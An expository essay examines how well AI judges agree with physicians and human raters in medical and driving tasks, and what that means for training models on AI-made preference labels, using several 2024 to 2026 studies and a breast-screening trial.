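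Raw agreement can make a judge look better than it is. *MAM-AI* (2026), which describes a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, compared five judges with physicians on 6,853 HealthBench items. Physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met, so a judge that marked every criterion as met would agree with them 77% of the time. GPT-5 was too strict, marking criteria as met nearly 19 percentage points less often than the physicians did, while the largest open models were too lenient. A judge that is equally strict about everything does little harm in GRPO, because GRPO compares answers to the same question. But a judge that is strict mainly about one kind of criterion or one style of writing can change which answer scores highest.

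The same problem affects the result in *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), where GPT-5.4-mini and eight trained annotators agreed on 95.4% of 3,864 marks. That agreement would give a kappa of 0.91 if half of the criteria were met, but only 0.51 if 95% were met. The answers also all came from one model, GLM-5.

### The best judge changes with the task

In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) gathered 9,217 scores that 11 physicians had given to answers by clinicians and AI models. They then had Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 score the same answers using the published rubrics.

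| Task | Agreement between physicians | Best AI judge's agreement with physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult published diagnoses | 92% | 87% (GPT-5) |
| Written reasoning about a case | 77% | 82% (Claude) |
| Real emergency department cases | 88% | 91% (Claude) |
| Diagnostic cases with a 19-point rubric | 67% | 68% (Gemini) |
| Decisions about treatment | 95% | 84% (Claude) |

The right-hand column overstates how well the judges would do in practice, because a developer would have to know in advance which one to use. On the 19-point rubric, Claude and GPT-5 agreed with physicians only 28% and 30% of the time. Adding a fixed correction for strictness wouldn't help, because Claude was the harshest of the three judges on the published diagnoses, giving an average score of 71% against the physicians' 88%, but the most lenient on the emergency cases.

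A small amount of expert scoring fixed much of this. Buckley and colleagues built PrecepTron by training Qwen3-32B, an open model that a hospital can run on its own computer, on 2 to 46 physician-scored cases per task. Training raised the model's agreement with physicians from 82% to 92% on the published diagnoses and from 46% to 61% on the 19-point rubric. Putting scored examples in the prompt instead of training on them gave inconsistent results, and on one task agreement fell from 76% to 67%.

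On the emergency cases, however, raw agreement rose but kappa fell from 0.68 to 0.60. This can happen when a judge gives common scores more often and rare scores, which usually matter most in a safety project, less often.

Even a perfectly trained marker inherits the gaps in the rubric, such as the missing *Gericke* case in PRBench's New Hampshire task.

### Judging without expert criteria

The evidence is weaker when the AI judge has to supply the standard itself. In an early study, *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024), ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists chose between answers by GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Each group judged answers to 25 questions in its own field. GPT-4 and lay people recruited online judged the same pairs.

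| Who chose the same answer | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and experts | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4, told to act as an expert, and experts | 68% | 64% |
| Experts with each other | 75% | 72% |
| GPT-4 and lay people | 80% | 80% |

Guessing would give about 50% agreement. GPT-4 scored a little over halfway between that and the experts' level of agreement in dietetics, and a little under halfway in mental health. Szymanski and colleagues suggest that it agreed more with lay people because developers had trained it largely on their preferences. If so, replacing experts with such a judge brings back the non-expert labels that the developer was trying to avoid.

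The written explanations support this. GPT-4 tended to treat a more detailed answer as a clearer one, while the experts wanted short, plain advice. One psychologist called an answer harmful because it told the person what they probably had based on a couple of vague symptoms. GPT-4 did not flag problems of this kind.

The percentages are rough. All the figures for GPT-4 are multiples of 4%, which suggests that each is based on only 25 questions, so telling GPT-4 to act as an expert probably changed one answer in each field. GPT-4 is also long out of date, but newer studies cited in *AI Consilium* (2026) had similar results. In one, the best of five AI judges reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria, and combining the judges helped little. In another, ratings from more than 400 physicians differed substantially from those of AI judges. *AI Consilium* recommends checking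 a judge against physicians separately for each criterion, which would catch a judge that is reliable about tone but not about doses.

Driving provides a more recent example. For FluidTest, Sun and colleagues asked AI models whether a car's planned path added a threat that the recorded path did not. Without extra training, Qwen3.5-9B was right 55% of the time and ChatGPT 5.4-Mini 50%, about the same as guessing. ChatGPT raised no false alarms but caught only 8% of the threats, so training labels based on its answers would have marked nearly every dangerous path as safe.

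After training on the human labels, a smaller Qwen model was right 83% of the time and caught every threat in the test. But the test was tiny. The published percentages are consistent with 10 correct judgments on 12 scenes, which would give a 95% confidence interval of about 52% to 98%. In a separate test, a model of the same size scored 72%, and then 100% once Sun and colleagues removed the scenes on which people had disagreed. Human labels seem to help, but the 83% is too uncertain to rely on, and the 100% is weak evidence of how well the model judges hard scenes because it excludes the disputed ones.

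### Training on an AI judge's preferences

Training a system on a judge's preferences and having someone else check the result is a more direct test of the judge than measuring agreement. Xu, Jerfel and colleagues did this at Waymo in *VL-DPO* (2026), with a model that predicts where a self-driving car should go. The model proposed 12 paths for each scene. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro looked at the camera images and a top-down drawing of each path, described the hazards step by step, and picked the best path. Pairing its choice with each of the other 11 gave 11 preferences per scene for DPO.

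The main result is an 11.94% higher Rater Feedback Score, measured against human ratings held out from training. Less than half of the gain came from Gemini.

| Training | Rater Feedback Score |
|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 7.29 |
| Gemini's preferences only | 7.44 |
| Copying the path that human raters scored highest | 7.84 |
| Copying that path, then human preferences | 8.01 |
| Copying that path, then Gemini's preferences | 8.16 |

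Copying the paths that people rated highest accounted for 0.55 of the total gain of 0.87 points. Gemini's preferences alone added 0.15 points, but also increased the car's average distance from the preferred path from 3.1 to 3.8 metres. Gemini's preferences were much more useful when added to human feedback than when used instead of it.

Gemini's apparent advantage over people in the last two rows may reflect the number of labels as well as their quality, because each scene had 11 pairs from Gemini and only three from the human raters. By the human ratings, the paths Gemini picked scored 7.30 on average, barely better than the 7.23 for the paths the model already considered most likely. The real advantage of an AI judge may be its low cost, which lets a developer have it compare every path.

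In *Gaokerena*, Ghassabi, Baradaran Kashani and colleagues (2026) trained a small Persian-language medical model on about 11,000 AI-made preference pairs. They gave the starting model multiple-choice medical questions with known answers. When it got one wrong, a stronger DeepSeek model usually received the correct answer and wrote reasoning that led to it. That reasoning became the preferred response, and the small model's mistake became the rejected one. In about one pair in twenty, DeepSeek only criticised the mistake, and the small model then corrected itself.

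The resulting model, Gaokerena-R, scored 52.98% on a translated medical exam when it reasoned step by step, answered each question five times and took a vote. The starting model scored 46.64% when it answered each question once, directly and without reasoning. Gaokerena-R scored 46.28% when it answered the same way, slightly below the starting model. Ghassabi and colleagues do not report the starting model's score with the same voting, so the effect of the AI-made preferences is unknown. A sister model trained on Persian medical articles and doctors' replies to patients scored 49.31% when answering directly.

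These results were scored against an answer key, and no doctor graded the model's advice. The key also brought expert knowledge into the training, because the exam's writers had decided which answers were right. The training in *Gaokerena* is therefore closer to using automatic checks than to letting an AI decide what good medicine is. Ghassabi and colleagues state that the models are not good enough for direct clinical use.

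### Sending people only the doubtful cases

A developer could combine cheap AI labels with a few expert ones by having the AI judge refer cases to experts when it is unsure, but this works only if the judge can detect its own uncertainty. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) points out that medical language models often fail to abstain when they are uncertain, and that it remains unclear whether AI judges can do so.

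*RLTHF* avoids the problem by looking for labels that don't fit the rest. People had to label only 6% of the roughly 161,000 pairs of chatbot conversations. If doctors had to compare those pairs at half an hour each, as in *ProMedical*, labelling all of them would take about 80,000 hours, and labelling 6% would take under 5,000. On a second dataset, of summaries, human labels on 7% of the pairs raised accuracy from 78.8% to 88.0%.

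The method also worked with a weaker judge. GPT-4o mini began 2.6 points behind GPT-4o on the conversations and 5.6 points behind on the summaries, but the difference almost disappeared after people had labelled 10% of the pairs.

The saving is less certain than the experiment makes it look, for two reasons. First, the researchers thought the original human labels contained many mistakes, so they trained a reward model on them and reversed every label it disagreed with, 25% of those for conversations and 20% of those for summaries. They then used the corrected labels as the human standard, so a reward model had already removed many of the labels that another reward model would find hard to learn. Second, another AI judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared the chatbots that Xu and colleagues trained on the finished data. It favoured the *RLTHF* version over a basic model in 58.1% of comparisons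 on the conversations, against 55.7% for a version trained on the full set of human labels and 49.2% for one trained on GPT-4o's labels alone.

Medicine would also expose two weak points in the procedure. *RLTHF* reverses the labels that the reward model disagrees with most strongly, without having a person check them. The reward model could strongly disagree with a correct label about a rare drug interaction, because most similar answers contain no interaction. People check fewer than 0.1% of the pairs on which the reward model and the judge agree most, or at most 161 pairs for 161,000 conversations. If the judge repeated a mistake in 1% of the pairs, the sample would contain one or two examples, which a reviewer could easily dismiss as isolated errors.

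### When models know more than their raters

The hardest objection to expert feedback is that experts may no longer deserve to be the standard. Buckley and colleagues used PrecepTron to rescore five published studies and reproduced their main findings. In two of those studies, GPT-4's diagnoses and treatment decisions were about as good as or better than those of physicians who had their usual reference sources. In another, OpenAI's o1 matched internal medicine physicians on real emergency cases at every stage from triage to admission, and much stronger models have since replaced both GPT-4 and o1.

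Some of these scores may overstate the models' ability. When Buckley and colleagues showed GPT-5 only the first 50 tokens (about 40 words) of difficult published cases, its list of ten possible diagnoses included the right one 42% of the time, and its top choice was right 12% of the time. Given the same amount of text, it earned at least 80% of the marks on four of five questions about treatment. A rubric that gives high marks to answers written before the test results appear is probably rewarding good guesses, though that may not explain why a physician would score lower on the same rubric.

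If a model is better than its raters, their labels can hold it back. If most doctors reject a correct answer, training makes the model less likely to give it. For example, doctors who blamed stomach ulcers on stress would have trained a chatbot to do the same.

Expert mistakes don't always hold a model back. If doctors err at random, a reward model fitted to many labels can be more accurate than any one doctor. People can also recognise work they could not have produced. When physicians did the scoring, GPT-4 did as well as physicians, so the scorers could evidently see merit in answers better than their colleagues'. Expert labels hold a model back when experts share a mistake or can't tell which of two very good answers is better.

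Because experts make mistakes, an AI judge's agreement with them can't by itself show whether the judge is better than they are. Suppose experts label 100 answers as safe or unsafe and get 80 right. Two AI judges could each agree with the experts on exactly 80 answers, even if one judge is right on all 100 and the other on only 60.

| | Judge that knows more | Judge that shares the experts' mistakes |
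|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the experts, who are right | 80 | 60 |
| Agrees with the experts, who are wrong | 0 | 20 |
| Disagrees with the experts and is right | 20 | 0 |
| Disagrees with the experts and is wrong | 0 | 20 |
| **Correct verdicts** | **100** | **60** |

A developer who saw only the 80% agreement would have no reason to choose one judge over the other. Training for closer agreement would also make the better judge worse, because it could agree more only by copying the experts' mistakes. PrecepTron may show a mild form of this problem. It gave full marks to one of GPT-5's diagnoses that Buckley and colleagues consider borderline, and they suggest it had learned leniency from the physicians who trained it.

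The cases where an AI judge and an expert disagree are more informative than the rate at which they agree. A developer could have new experts check each disputed answer against reference works, without telling them which verdict came from the AI, and count how often each side was right. Cecil and Freedman's study came close to this, but its adjudicators read GPT-5's comments before they decided. New experts may also make the same mistakes as the original experts.

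### What patient outcomes can settle

When an AI system and two radiologists disagree about a breast scan, the woman's health over the next two years provides evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's reading, whereas a third radiologist would only add another opinion. A Swedish trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening in which radiologists used AI. Gommers and colleagues (2026) published the full results in *The Lancet*, including the cancers diagnosed between screening rounds.

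Radiologists with AI found 80.5% of the cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and did not raise more false alarms. These percentages could be calculated only after the follow-up, when the cancers that screening had missed appeared. If the researchers had scored the AI by how often it agreed with radiologists, every extra cancer it helped to find would have counted as an error.

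The trial did not test RLHF, or AI without radiologists. It also left open whether finding more cancers with AI benefits patients. It does so only if some of those cancers would otherwise have caused harm, and a drop in cancers appearing between screening rounds is better evidence of that. The rate of such cancers was 12% lower with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76, but a difference of that size could be due to chance. A trial would need nearly 600,000 women in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A chatbot developer could face a similar problem in testing whether expert labels or AI labels led to fewer serious bleeds.

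Developers could use old cases to compare doctors with an AI judge without waiting for outcomes. They could take patients whose eventual diagnosis is known, hide that diagnosis, and have the doctors and the AI judge grade the same answers about those patients. The grades that better matched the actual diagnoses would deserve more weight in training. The records would have to be absent from the judge's training data, since it might otherwise have memorized the diagnoses. This method would work only for questions that can be checked against outcomes, which excludes questions such as whether a chatbot should remind every user that it is an AI.
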